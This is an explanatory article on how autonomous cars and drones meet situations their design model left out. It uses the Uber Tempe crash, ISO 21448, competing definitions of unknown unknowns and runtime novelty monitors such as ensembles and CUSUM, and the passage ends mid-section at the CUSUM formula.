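# Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Driving and Flight: Detecting and Adapting to What the Design Left Out

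## What a driving or flight planner assumes

An autonomous car or drone has a planner, software that chooses its path and speed for the next few seconds. The planner uses a model of how the vehicle moves, what surrounds it, what other road or air users will do, and which rules apply. Engineers set most of that model before release. In service, the vehicle encounters things the model leaves out. Some of these are unknown unknowns, situations or changes that nobody represented in design or testing and that become apparent only in use.

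Records of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, show in unusual detail how an omission affects a planner. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo running experimental self-driving software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. A human operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's logs to reconstruct what the software computed in the last seconds. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, about 350 feet away, and the software tracked her until the crash.

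Uber's software detected Herzberg but failed to predict her path correctly. It sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other", and predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a travel lane, for example, was normally expected to continue along that lane. The software gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as standing still. It also gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but could still predict a crossing from a person's measured velocity if it classified that person as a pedestrian without interruption. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time her classification changed, the software also stopped using her earlier positions, which showed that she was moving across the road.

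| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
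| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on its path |

With only 1.2 seconds left before impact, the software computed that it could no longer avoid a collision by steering. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, because it feared the car would react violently to false alarms, and it relied on the operator to take over. She was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit Herzberg.

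The NTSB faulted much besides the prediction software, including Uber's lax supervision of its operators and its decision to switch off the Volvo's own emergency braking. People at Uber knew that pedestrians cross away from crosswalks. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and the company trained them for such encounters. But nobody had added such crossings to the goals the software used to predict paths.

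### One planning cycle

A planner runs in short cycles. In each one, it takes in new sensor data, predicts how the surroundings will change, generates candidate paths, scores them, and passes the best one to the controls. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes PDM-Closed, a planner simple enough to work through with numbers, and reports tests of it in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving.

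nuPlan spares the planner the work of sensing: it supplies an accurate map and the exact position, heading and speed of every road user. PDM-Closed predicts that each of them will hold its present speed and direction for the next 8 seconds. It then generates 15 candidates by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions in the lane: the centreline and one metre to either side. An older formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, sets the acceleration along each candidate:

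dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the target speed and s the gap to the vehicle ahead. Engineers choose the acceleration limit a, the safety margin s\* and the exponent δ by hand. On an empty road the car accelerates until v comes close to v₀. As the gap shrinks towards s\*, the last term cancels the acceleration, and at smaller gaps the car brakes.

PDM-Closed simulates every candidate over 4 seconds in 0.1-second steps, scores the results for compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort, and selects the candidate with the highest score. If even that candidate leads to a predicted collision within 2 seconds, the planner orders an emergency stop. One pass takes about 90 milliseconds.

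Control engineers have a compact notation for all this. The state x collects the numbers that describe the vehicle at one moment, such as position, heading and speed, and for a drone also altitude and tilt. The control u collects the commands: steering and acceleration in a car, rotor thrusts in a drone. The dynamics f is the rule that turns the present state and control into the next state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

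Constraints mark out the states and controls that a plan may use. The car has to stay on the road and clear of the predicted positions of others, and it can brake only as hard as its brakes allow. A cost c(x, u) attaches a number to whatever the designers want to avoid, such as delay or harsh braking. The planner looks for the controls that make the total cost over the next H steps as small as possible:

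minimise c(x(0), u(0)) + … + c(x(H−1), u(H−1)), subject to the dynamics and the constraints

PDM-Closed sets H to 40, compares 15 candidates instead of running the full search, and maximises a score instead of minimising a cost. A planner can solve the optimisation perfectly and still produce a dangerous plan if f, the constraints or the cost describe the world wrongly.

### The four parts of the design model

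The design model is all the assumptions that the planner's makers fixed before release. It covers the vehicle's dynamics, the objects and surroundings, the behaviour of others, and the rules.

For the dynamics of the car, PDM-Closed uses the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and takes it that neither slides sideways. In a common version, a car with wheelbase L, speed v and steering angle φ changes its heading θ in a time step Δt according to

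θ(t+1) = θ(t) + Δt · (v(t)/L) · tan φ(t)

The equation doesn't include tyre grip, so it predicts the same turn on ice as on dry asphalt. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem in a future delivery drone whose controller relies on a learned model of its motion. As the drone's actuators, such as its motors, slowly wear, the model's predictions can become dangerously inaccurate.

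The design model represents objects and surroundings with maps and lists of categories. Uber's map held road markings, kerbs, signals and buildings, and its software sorted objects into a handful of classes, which failed in Tempe. *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (Hawke, E and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the driving company Wayve, gives a pedestrian walking a bicycle as an example of what a system with hand-made categories can misclassify. The delivery drone has to avoid power lines and trees, and Sinha and colleagues point out that its engineers cannot anticipate every obstacle at design time.

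Assumptions about how others will behave can be crude, like PDM-Closed's assumption that they keep a constant speed and direction, or elaborate, like Uber's goals for each class of object. A delivery drone needs similar forecasts for the other delivery drones in its airspace. The last assumptions concern rules. PDM-Closed derives its target speeds from the posted limit, and its score penalises driving against the direction of traffic. The drone has to meet aviation regulators' safety requirements, which can include an altitude limit or a ban on flying over certain sites.

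A planner's performance depends greatly on how well these assumptions fit the test. PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100 on ordinary nuPlan scenes with reactive traffic. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) tested it and other leading planners in simulated rare situations, where PDM-Closed still came first, but with an overall score of 42. In the scenes with jaywalkers, it did worse than the plain Intelligent Driver Model on which it builds. The paper points to the short time horizon over which PDM-Closed evaluates its speed profiles, another value its designers had fixed in advance.

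### Hand-built and learned planners

Uber's test car had a modular system, in which separate components handle perception, prediction, planning and control. Each has a clear job, and engineers can often trace a failure to one of them. The weakness of this design is in how the components pass information to each other. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that a prediction module may produce forecasts that the planning module cannot use well, or discard information the sensors captured. The alternative is an end-to-end system, which developers train as a whole, from sensor data to planned path, with driving as the final objective.

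Many learned planners keep the cycle of candidates and scores. In the system that *RiSE-Drive* (2026) takes as its baseline, one network turns camera images into a compact description of the scene, another proposes a set of paths, and a third scores them. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) writes the choice as

τ\* = arg max s(τ, o)

where o stands for the sensor observations, τ for a candidate path from a fixed collection, and s for the learned score. No engineer writes down a goal for pedestrians or a safety margin here. The assumptions lie in the training data, and according to *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) almost all end-to-end planners learn by imitating recorded expert driving, from which they easily pick up shortcuts that hold only in those recordings.

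A planner trained to imitate good drivers sees few examples of how to get back on the road, because good drivers seldom end up half off it. Once the planner strays a little, it enters states that are rare in its data, makes larger errors there, and strays further. Dauner and colleagues measured the effect with PDM-Open, a small network trained to reproduce human paths. It scored 86 out of 100 at forecasting what the human driver had done, against 42 for PDM-Closed. In simulated driving, with traffic that reacted to the planners, PDM-Open scored 54 and PDM-Closed 92.

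That 2023 result does not show that hand-written rules are better in general. *CaRL* (2025) reported the first purely learned planner to beat PDM-Closed both in traffic that reacts to the car and in traffic that replays a recording. The planner was trained with reinforcement learning, improving by trial and error in a simulator that rewards good driving. This eases the shortage of recovery examples but moves the assumptions into the simulator's traffic and physics and into the choice of rewards.

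Commercial systems now mix the approaches. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large learned model that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the robotaxi, and a separate onboard layer that verifies those paths. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer checks each path against physical limits and traffic law, and that the car uses its detailed map as one more input alongside the sensors. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds that Tesla and Wayve describe their learned systems in much the same terms.

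The change to trained networks makes some unknown unknowns harder to find but may help a car handle others. After the Tempe crash, Uber's engineers could find the missing goal in their software and add it. A trained network has no equivalent line of code to inspect, and a gap in its data may go unnoticed until a car meets a situation the data left out. But a network with broad training may cope with something that nobody listed. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning beside an open lane, and a model trained on general images and text can prompt the car to take another route. Broad training also has limits. In 2026 Waymo recalled cars because some had driven into flooded roads (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026), and later because some had entered closed freeway lanes (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

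### The operational design domain

Developers can simplify the task by restricting where and when the vehicle drives. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions under which it "is specifically designed to function", according to a definition from the engineering society SAE International that BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces. These conditions can include weather, geography, time of day, and whether certain kinds of traffic or road are present. The term comes from road vehicles, but the idea also applies to drones, where the conditions include wind and airspace.

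In Tempe, Uber tested only on mapped routes on urban and rural roads, at up to 45 mph. It excluded highways, heavy rain and snow, but allowed night driving. The software would start only on a mapped route, while the operator had to watch the weather. On the night of the crash, the car met all of these conditions. It was on its usual loop, below the speed cap, on a dry road with street lighting.

An operational design domain therefore gives limited protection against surprises, because it describes operating conditions but not everything that may happen within them. The University of York's safety guidance, *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, asks developers to show that a vehicle drives safely inside its defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. Such a detector would not have been triggered on Mill Avenue, because the defined conditions still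 held. The UN regulation on automated driving, adopted in June 2026, sets a broader standard. UN News (2026) reports that automated driving must match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. Meeting that standard would include anticipating the occasional jaywalker, as a competent driver does, even if the specification doesn't mention one.

### Three tasks after a surprise

When the design model turns out to be wrong on the road, the vehicle has to notice the problem, stay safe in the meantime, and use the new information in its planning. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) names the same three tasks in its title. Sinha and colleagues divide the problem similarly, but they assign much of the improvement to retraining away from the road, on data the vehicles collect.

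The tasks call for different abilities, and a vehicle can manage one without the others. In Tempe, the classification kept switching between "vehicle" and "other", which was a usable warning that the software had no good category for what lay ahead. The car could have slowed down without identifying the object. Predicting that it would keep moving across the road required a change to the model, which Uber's engineers made after the crash. They let the software assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, and they kept an object's past positions when its class changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the September 2018 version of the software classified Herzberg correctly at about 290 feet and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. That version came about six months after the crash, whereas the car had 5.6 seconds between first detection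 and impact.

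## What counts as an unknown unknown

It is hard to say whether the pedestrian's crossing in Tempe was an unknown unknown, because Uber's staff expected jaywalkers but its software had no goal for them. The answer depends on whose knowledge counts, and writers on autonomous vehicles disagree. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026) surveys 186 studies of machines that sense and act on the physical world, and reports that research communities use the vocabulary of uncertainty in different ways. The definition matters in practice because a developer who takes unknown unknowns to be strange camera images will build a different detector from one who takes them to be changes in how the vehicle moves.

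### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is the car industry's standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken. It covers gaps in the specification and technical limits such as a sensor's range. Hardware failures and software bugs fall under another standard, ISO 26262. ISO (2022) gives the example of a car that cannot process an uncommon road sign because the sign is missing from the specification.

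The standard sorts scenarios by whether developers know of them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list the four areas that result:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Area 3 comes closest to the unknown unknown. The standard's predecessor, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), describes how developers shrink Area 3. Each hazardous scenario they discover moves to Area 2, and then to Area 1 once they improve the function or restrict its use. The same gap can therefore be unknown at release and known a year later. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) uses "known" to mean known in advance to occur in operation.

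*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) points out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. Risk also depends on how often a scenario occurs and how much harm it does, so a thousand rare scenarios may matter less than one common one. Developers can evaluate known scenarios one at a time, but they need statistics to evaluate unknown ones.

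A long test drive can put a limit on the unknown without naming a single scenario. Suppose hazardous behaviour occurs at random, at an average rate of λ per kilometre. The probability of driving n kilometres without any is

P = e^(−λn)

If incidents occurred on average once per 10 million kilometres, a fleet would have only a 5% chance of covering 30 million kilometres without one. A clean record over that distance is therefore good evidence that the rate is lower. This evidence applies only to the roads, weather and software of the test, and does not show what the remaining unknown scenarios are.

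Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, criticise the standard for assuming that developers can write a complete enough specification before release. They add that an unforeseen event can force a car out of its operational design domain with little warning, and that a definition of safety should require an acceptable response when this happens.

### The error lattice

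ISO's "known" is usually read as known to the system's developers. But others in the field may know of a problem that these developers don't know about, or know about and haven't addressed. In *Detection of Unknown-Unknowns in Human-in-Loop Human-in-Plant Systems*, Maity, Banerjee and Gupta (2023) account for this with an "error lattice" that gives each error two labels, one for the particular system and one for the field.

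| System | Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | The system has a safeguard that is common knowledge in the field | A faulty angle-of-attack sensor in an aircraft |
| Known | Unknown | Safeguards exist but often fail, in this system and in others | Object detection in partly automated cars |
| Unknown | Known | The field knows the error, but this system has no safeguard | An aircraft whose buyer opted out of a module for disengaging MCAS, an automatic flight-control function |
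| Unknown | Unknown | Nobody tested the system for the error, and the field had never seen it | An insulin cartridge fault, before it first occurred |

The cartridge fault affected the Medtronic 670G, an artificial pancreas that measures a patient's glucose and doses insulin automatically. The fault held back insulin while the pump's logs looked normal. A user who saw high glucose would follow the usual advice and take an extra dose, sometimes by entering a meal they hadn't eaten. The held-back insulin and the extra dose could then together push blood sugar dangerously low. Neither the engineers' tests nor the user's training covered that combination.

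The lattice is useful because different kinds of error need different remedies. If the field already has a safeguard, developers can adapt it to their system, but an error new to everyone first has to be discovered. The labels don't always match their definitions, though. Maity and colleagues say the second label records whether anyone in the field has observed the error, yet they mark object detection "unknown" there. Engineers have often seen object detection fail, but they lack a reliable fix.

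### Unknown to whom?

Madala and Do (2021), in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, make the term relative to an observer, who may be an engineer, the whole vehicle or one learned model inside it. They divide everything there is to know, U, into the observer's knowledge K and the rest, N. K in turn consists of direct knowledge D and whatever the observer infers from it, I:

U = K ∪ N, K = D ∪ I

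The categories depend on whether something lies within the observer's knowledge and whether the observer notices it when it matters. A known unknown is outside the observer's knowledge, but the observer notices that something is there, as when a monitor detects that a model's uncertainty about an input is high. An unknown known is within the observer's knowledge but goes unnoticed. An unknown unknown is outside the observer's knowledge and also goes unnoticed.

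The same event can be a different kind of unknown for different observers. If a model detects a pedestrian in one camera frame and misses the same person in the next, the pedestrian is an unknown known for the model, because it has learned to recognise people. The cause of the lapse may be an unknown unknown for the engineers. Madala and Do's example of an unknown known for the vehicle is a pedestrian whom the lidar (a laser scanner) detects but the cameras miss. If the software gives the cameras priority, the vehicle ignores the correct information it has. Their example of an unknown unknown for engineers is a pedestrian in a reflective costume, which nobody had thought of before the collision.

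On this account, the crossing in Tempe was an unknown known for Uber's engineers. The account is less consistent about learned models. Madala and Do write that a condition unknown to the engineers is also unknown to the vehicle, but they also say that a trained model may respond correctly to things that weren't in its training data. The second claim fits learned planners better, and it means that an engineer's unknown unknown can pass without incident, perhaps without anyone finding out about it.

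### Known unknowns, edge cases and anomalies

Engineers often describe a known unknown as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge and which more data could reduce. In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2023) contrast this with the unknown unknown, which they call "ontological" uncertainty, where the model omits something relevant altogether. In their example, an astronomer models two planets as points. If the planets are lumpy, the predicted orbits will be slightly off, and better measurements of the planets will improve the predictions. But if there is a third planet that the model leaves out, no measurement of the first two will correct the model.

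Gansch and Adee's rule of thumb is that epistemic uncertainty concerns a model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty concerns its correctness, though they admit that the boundary is blurred. Tyre grip shows why. A planner that sets its grip coefficient too high has a wrong value for something it represents. PDM-Closed's steering model has no grip coefficient, so ice lies outside the model even though its designers certainly knew about ice. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives a clear example of a known unknown. Based on past missions, a robot expects one change in visibility to have a probability of 0.3, but a large body of muddy water raises that probability to 0.8. The robot detects the conflict with its earlier estimate and increases the uncertainty in its estimate.

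An edge case is a rare or extreme situation within the task, such as a child running out from behind a parked lorry at dusk. Engineers can list edge cases and test them, and once listed, an edge case is no longer an unknown unknown. An unknown unknown can also be common, as jaywalkers were on Uber's test route.

An anomaly is an observation that stands out from what is normal, whether or not anyone foresaw its cause. Ordinary sensor noise can produce an anomaly that engineers planned for, but the cartridge fault produced no anomaly in the pump's logs.

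### The dispute over out-of-distribution inputs

An input is out-of-distribution if it is improbable under the distribution of the data on which a model was trained. *A Unified Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) attributes wrong driving decisions to such inputs. *Unsupervised Unknown Unknown Detection in Active Learning* (Rajendran, Espinoza and colleagues) defines unknown unknowns as data points outside the distribution of known data. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) instead uses the term for wrong answers that a model gives with high confidence. These errors typically come from a mismatch between the training data and the data the model encounters in use, but a confident error counts whatever its cause.

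In *Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems*, Banerjee and Gupta (2026) define unknown unknowns broadly, as scenarios that occur in use but were absent from development and testing. They then state that unknown unknowns are not out-of-distribution, because they stem from changes in a system's dynamics that do not change the distribution of the data.

A simplified steering fault shows how this can happen. Let u be the steering command and y the rate at which the car turns, and suppose the car steers left and right equally often and equally hard. Normally y = k·u, for some positive number k. If someone connects the steering the wrong way round, y = −k·u, and the car turns left whenever the planner orders a right turn. If the same commands continue, the histograms of u and y are both unchanged, so a detector that checks each signal separately finds nothing unusual.

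But the distribution of the pairs (u, y) has changed completely. Before the fault, a right-hand command went with a right-hand turn, and now that combination never occurs. Whether the fault is "out-of-distribution" depends on which distribution one means. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) uses the phrase for changed dynamics, which is close to the opposite of Banerjee and Gupta's usage. Yet a licensing page that names both of them and Maity as inventors, Skysong Innovations' *Framework for Early Detection of Unknown-Unknowns* (2025), mentions out-of-distribution conditions when it describes unknown unknowns.

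Much of the dispute is therefore about words. Banerjee and Gupta are right that a detector that looks only for unusual readings can miss a change in how the readings relate to each other, but "hidden dynamics change" is a clearer name for such an event. Their definition is too narrow to cover unknown unknowns in general, because an object that no engineer listed may well look strange to a camera. It can also include too much, because engineers may have foreseen a worn motor even if its sensor readings stay within their usual range.

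### Four hard cases

The flooded roads behind one of Waymo's 2026 recalls suggest a hard case, in which a car detects the water and enters anyway. Koopman and Widen describe two more. One robotaxi drove through a construction zone, a familiar sight to human drivers, and got stuck in wet concrete. Another hit the rear of a bus it was following. Buses are common, but this one had a pivot in the middle, so its front and rear halves could point in different directions. The software detected both halves but tracked the front and ignored the rear.

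The fourth case is Ingenuity, the small helicopter that NASA flew on Mars. Engineers designed it for up to five flights, and it made 72 in almost three years. It estimated its motion by tracking features on the ground with a downward-facing camera. Its designers had assumed flat terrain with plenty of texture, such as pebbles. On January 18, 2024, it flew over steep, nearly featureless sand ripples. About 20 seconds after take-off, the navigation software could no longer find enough features to track. NASA's investigation, published that December, concluded that Ingenuity most likely miscalculated its velocity, landed hard on a slope with too much sideways speed, and tilted so suddenly that its rotor blades snapped.

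The definitions classify these cases as follows, applying ISO's areas to Ingenuity by analogy:

| Case | ISO 21448 | Error lattice (system, field) | Vehicle as observer | Hidden dynamics change | Out-of-distribution input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood, detected and entered | Known scenario; the hazard may be unknown | Unknown, known | Unknown known | No | Unlikely, if the car recognised the water |
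| Wet concrete | Depends on how finely developers describe it | Unknown, known | Unknown unknown, if training left it out | No | Possibly |
| Ingenuity over sand | Known limitation | Unknown, known | Known unknown, if the software checks how many features it has | No | Yes, relative to the terrain assumed |
| Bus with a pivot | Area 3 until someone finds it | Possibly unknown, unknown | Unknown known | No | Possibly not, since each half looks familiar |

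The flood shows a weakness in the four areas. They classify scenarios, but developers can know about a scenario without knowing how their own car will respond to it. Everyone knows that roads flood, for example, yet developers may wrongly believe that their car will stop. They would then file the scenario in Area 1, as known and harmless, when it is hazardous.

Whether a scenario counts as unknown depends on how specific its description is. Any sensible list of driving scenarios includes "construction zone" but may omit "lane of fresh concrete with no barrier across it." A developer can therefore turn an unknown scenario into a known one by describing it more broadly, without making the car any safer.

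None of the four cases involves a hidden change in dynamics, at least until the wheels are in the water or the concrete. Under the broad definition, the bus is the best candidate for an unknown unknown. The flood and the construction zone qualify only if we count the vehicle's unexpected response as part of the situation. Ingenuity doesn't qualify because its designers knew it needed texture on the ground, and the mission lasted long enough to take it somewhere without any.

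### Preparing for what nobody has imagined

A familiar argument holds that nobody can prepare for unknown unknowns, because preparing for a situation requires imagining it, and by definition nobody has imagined an unknown unknown. Gansch and Adee defend a moderate version, arguing that tolerance built into a vehicle can hardly cope with ontological uncertainty because the vehicle's design reflects only what its makers knew. They put more trust in observing vehicles after release and updating them.

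The premise that preparation requires imagining the situation is false. A vehicle can check whether its own assumptions still hold, and this requires a list of the assumptions but no list of the ways they may break. A monitor can compare the next state that the planner predicts with what the sensors then measure:

r = ‖x(t+1) − f(x(t), u(t))‖

A monitor raises an alarm when the discrepancy r between the model's prediction and the measurement exceeds a chosen threshold. For a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres, travelling at 10 metres per second with its front wheels turned by 5 degrees, the bicycle model predicts a turn of about 18 degrees per second. If the car turns at only 10 degrees per second, something in the model is wrong. The cause may be ice, spilled oil, a damaged tyre or something no engineer has considered, and the same comparison detects them all. In Gansch and Adee's planet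 example, the orbits likewise depart from the prediction before anyone has thought of a third planet.

Maity and colleagues tested a related idea on the cartridge fault in a simulator. They gave their monitor the general form of the equations for glucose and insulin and data from normal operation, but no description of the fault. Glucose stayed above the safety limit of 70 mg/dl throughout, so a check on the limit alone would have missed the fault. But an index of how far the fitted equations had shifted rose to between 0.35 and 0.43, compared with a normal range of about −0.02 to 0.04. The test shows that the monitor can detect this fault without a description of it. It is much weaker evidence about faults that would also surprise the researchers, because they knew which fault they were looking for when they designed the test.

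A monitor of this kind can check only assumptions that lead to a measurable prediction. If a planner mistakes wet concrete for a finished road, its predictions may stay accurate until the wheels sink. Lakkaraju and colleagues face the same difficulty with a model's confident mistakes. The model's output doesn't reveal them, so their method gets the correct answers from an outside source.

Setting the threshold is also difficult, because no model is exact. Khan and colleagues describe a drone trying to hover at 10 metres while its barometer readings fluctuate and gusts push it up and down. A low threshold would trigger an alarm at every gust, while a high one would miss small faults or catch them late. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking was also meant to avoid false alarms. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* compared several detectors that rely on failed predictions, scoring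 them on accuracy, false alarms and delay, and found considerable room for improvement.

An alarm alone does not determine how the vehicle should respond. On ice, it should steer gently and allow more distance for braking, while a failing tyre may require it to stop. Stopping has its own risks, and Koopman and Widen note that robotaxis have obstructed emergency crews by halting in scenes they could not handle. Ingenuity had no satellite positioning on Mars, so even with a prompt warning in mid-flight, it would have had no reliable measure of its sideways speed.

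## Detecting an unfamiliar scene

A monitor that compares predicted with measured motion detects wet concrete only when the wheels sink. To react earlier, the vehicle has to detect from its cameras and other sensors that the scene ahead differs from its training data. A trained model does not give this warning by default, because it returns an answer even for unfamiliar input. Developers therefore add a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether the vehicle can still rely on its main system.

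### Disagreement among models

One kind of monitor trains several models on the same task and compares their outputs. The models learn much the same thing where training examples are plentiful. Where examples are missing, the data don't determine the answer, so small differences in how training began or which examples each model received can lead to very different outputs. The amount of disagreement is a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty.

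Filos and colleagues built a planner on this principle in 2020 and called it robust imitative planning. They trained each model in the ensemble on a random resample of recorded expert drives. Given an observation x and a candidate path y, model k returns q_k(y | x), the probability density of an expert driving that path in that scene. The logarithm of this density is the path's score. The variance of the scores across the models serves as the novelty signal:

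u(y) = Var_k [log q_k(y | x)]

The planner then compares the paths by their worst scores and picks the path whose worst score is best:

y\* = arg max_y min_k log q_k(y | x)

The full formula adds a term that rewards paths ending near the destination.

Suppose three models have learned to drive in a town without roundabouts, and the car now approaches one in a country that drives on the right. The following scores are invented:

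| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the island | −1 | −2 | −9 | −4 | −9 | 12.7 |
| Left, against the traffic | −7 | −1 | −10 | −6 | −10 | 14.0 |
| Round to the right | −5 | −4 | −6 | −5 | −6 | 0.7 |

With model 1 alone, the car would drive over the island, and with model 2 alone it would turn into oncoming traffic. Filos and colleagues also tested a milder rule, averaging the scores, but it still selects the path over the island because two models score that path highly. The worst-score rule selects the path round to the right because no model gives it a very low score, though none gives it a high one.

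The example also exposes two weaknesses in the alarm. First, the algorithm computes the variance of the plan it has chosen, so by avoiding disputed plans it also avoids triggering the alarm. Here the variance is only 0.7, although the scene is entirely new. Second, and more seriously, if model 3 had scored the island at −2 instead of −9, the variance for that plan would have been 0.2 and its worst score −2, and the car would have driven over the island without a warning. The training does not rule this out, because all three models learned from the same town.

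### The CARNOVEL benchmark

To test the planner, Filos and colleagues created CARNOVEL, a set of unfamiliar driving tasks in the open-source simulator CARLA. The models learned from CARLA's autopilot in a single town. They then had to complete routes with hills, roundabouts and turns at odd angles, none of which appeared in the training drives, as well as routes through a busy town. Each group of tasks had 40 to 110 trials. A trial succeeded if the car reached its destination without a collision or traffic violation.

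| Planner | Odd turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, worst score | 87% | 88% | 42% | 63% |
| Ensemble, average score | 84% | 98% | 38% | 65% |
| Ensemble, best score | 69% | 75% | 6% | 51% |
| Single model | 74% | 70% | 20% | 47% |

The single-model planner had almost solved an earlier CARLA benchmark, which tested it on the kinds of scenario it had trained on. It succeeded in only 20% of the roundabout trials, so the earlier result was a poor guide to its performance on unfamiliar roads. The third row is a control in which the planner uses an ensemble but judges each plan by its most favourable score. That planner did worse on roundabouts than the single model, so extra models help only if the planner combines their scores cautiously. Even the best planner failed in more than half of the roundabout trials. The results for odd turns are less clear, because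 their standard errors of 9 to 14 points are about as large as the differences between planners.

To test detection, the researchers collected 50 crashes per method and looked at the uncertainty four seconds before each one. The ensemble's variance was a useful warning signal, but the single model's likelihood was not. They also used the variance to decide when an adaptive version, AdaRIP, should ask an expert driver for help.

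The planner was slow when it optimised a new path. Choosing from a fixed library of 64 paths made it about 20 times faster and no worse on familiar roads, but the library was of no use in the novel scenes. This matters for learned planners that score a fixed set of paths, because a monitor can reject every path in the set without supplying a better one.

In a later review of about 160 publications, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) are more sceptical about ensembles. They judge ensembles and similar approximations insufficient for most safety-critical use during operation, but suitable for checking a model before release and for systems with lower safety requirements.

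Models that differ in more than their random starting values may share fewer mistakes. Bogdoll (2025), in *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*, paired two models that sort lidar points into moving and static ones. One had learned from human labels, the other from how points shift between successive scans. On ordinary drives they disagreed about roughly 5% of the points. A manual review of more than 20,000 frames showed that the disagreements exposed real errors, such as a moving cyclist and walking pedestrians whom the label-trained model had marked as static. But the review also found a few cases in which both models made the same mistake. In one, both marked two walking pedestrians as static, so the comparison gave no warning.

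The same disagreement was a poor detector of unusual objects. On 1,412 frames from CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes, about 13% of the points it flagged belonged to unusual objects, and it flagged about 26% of all the points on such objects. Some of the points it missed were never evaluated, because one of the models worked only within 25 metres and in view of the front camera.

### Other measures of novelty

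Hodge and colleagues catalogue many alternatives to an ensemble. Some convert an image into a list of numbers and measure its distance from the training images, or estimate how probable that list is under the training distribution. Others train an autoencoder on familiar data. This is a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, and a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests that the scene is new. The simplest methods use low confidence in the main model's output as the sign of a new scene.

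More recent methods use large models trained on images and text. According to the review, one such model, CLIP, detected unfamiliar images that closely resemble familiar ones with over 90% accuracy when researchers gave it the names of the unfamiliar classes. This is of limited help with unknown unknowns, because somebody has to supply the names. AESOP, another system in the review, uses a language model to help choose a fallback, a prepared safe action such as stopping. Hodge and colleagues also warn that the vast web data used to train a model may already include the test examples that are supposed to be new.

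The review uses traffic signs to show that a scene can be unfamiliar in different ways. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign lies outside the operational design domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, but may appear in too few training images for the model to learn. The model may also fail to learn a third sign that is well represented in the training data. A detector that compares new images with the training images may catch the first two signs, but it will classify the third as familiar even though the car will misread it.

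### Small errors that accumulate

Many of these methods judge a single image, but one observation is often ambiguous. In a hovering drone, several seconds of readings can distinguish a fault from gusts, because gusts cause errors in both directions while a fault keeps producing errors of the same kind. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a standard statistic for detecting when such persistent errors begin.

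Let ε be the prediction error at time t, f its distribution in normal operation and g its distribution after the change. CUSUM starts at zero and updates a running total S:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + ln [g(ε) / f(ε)])

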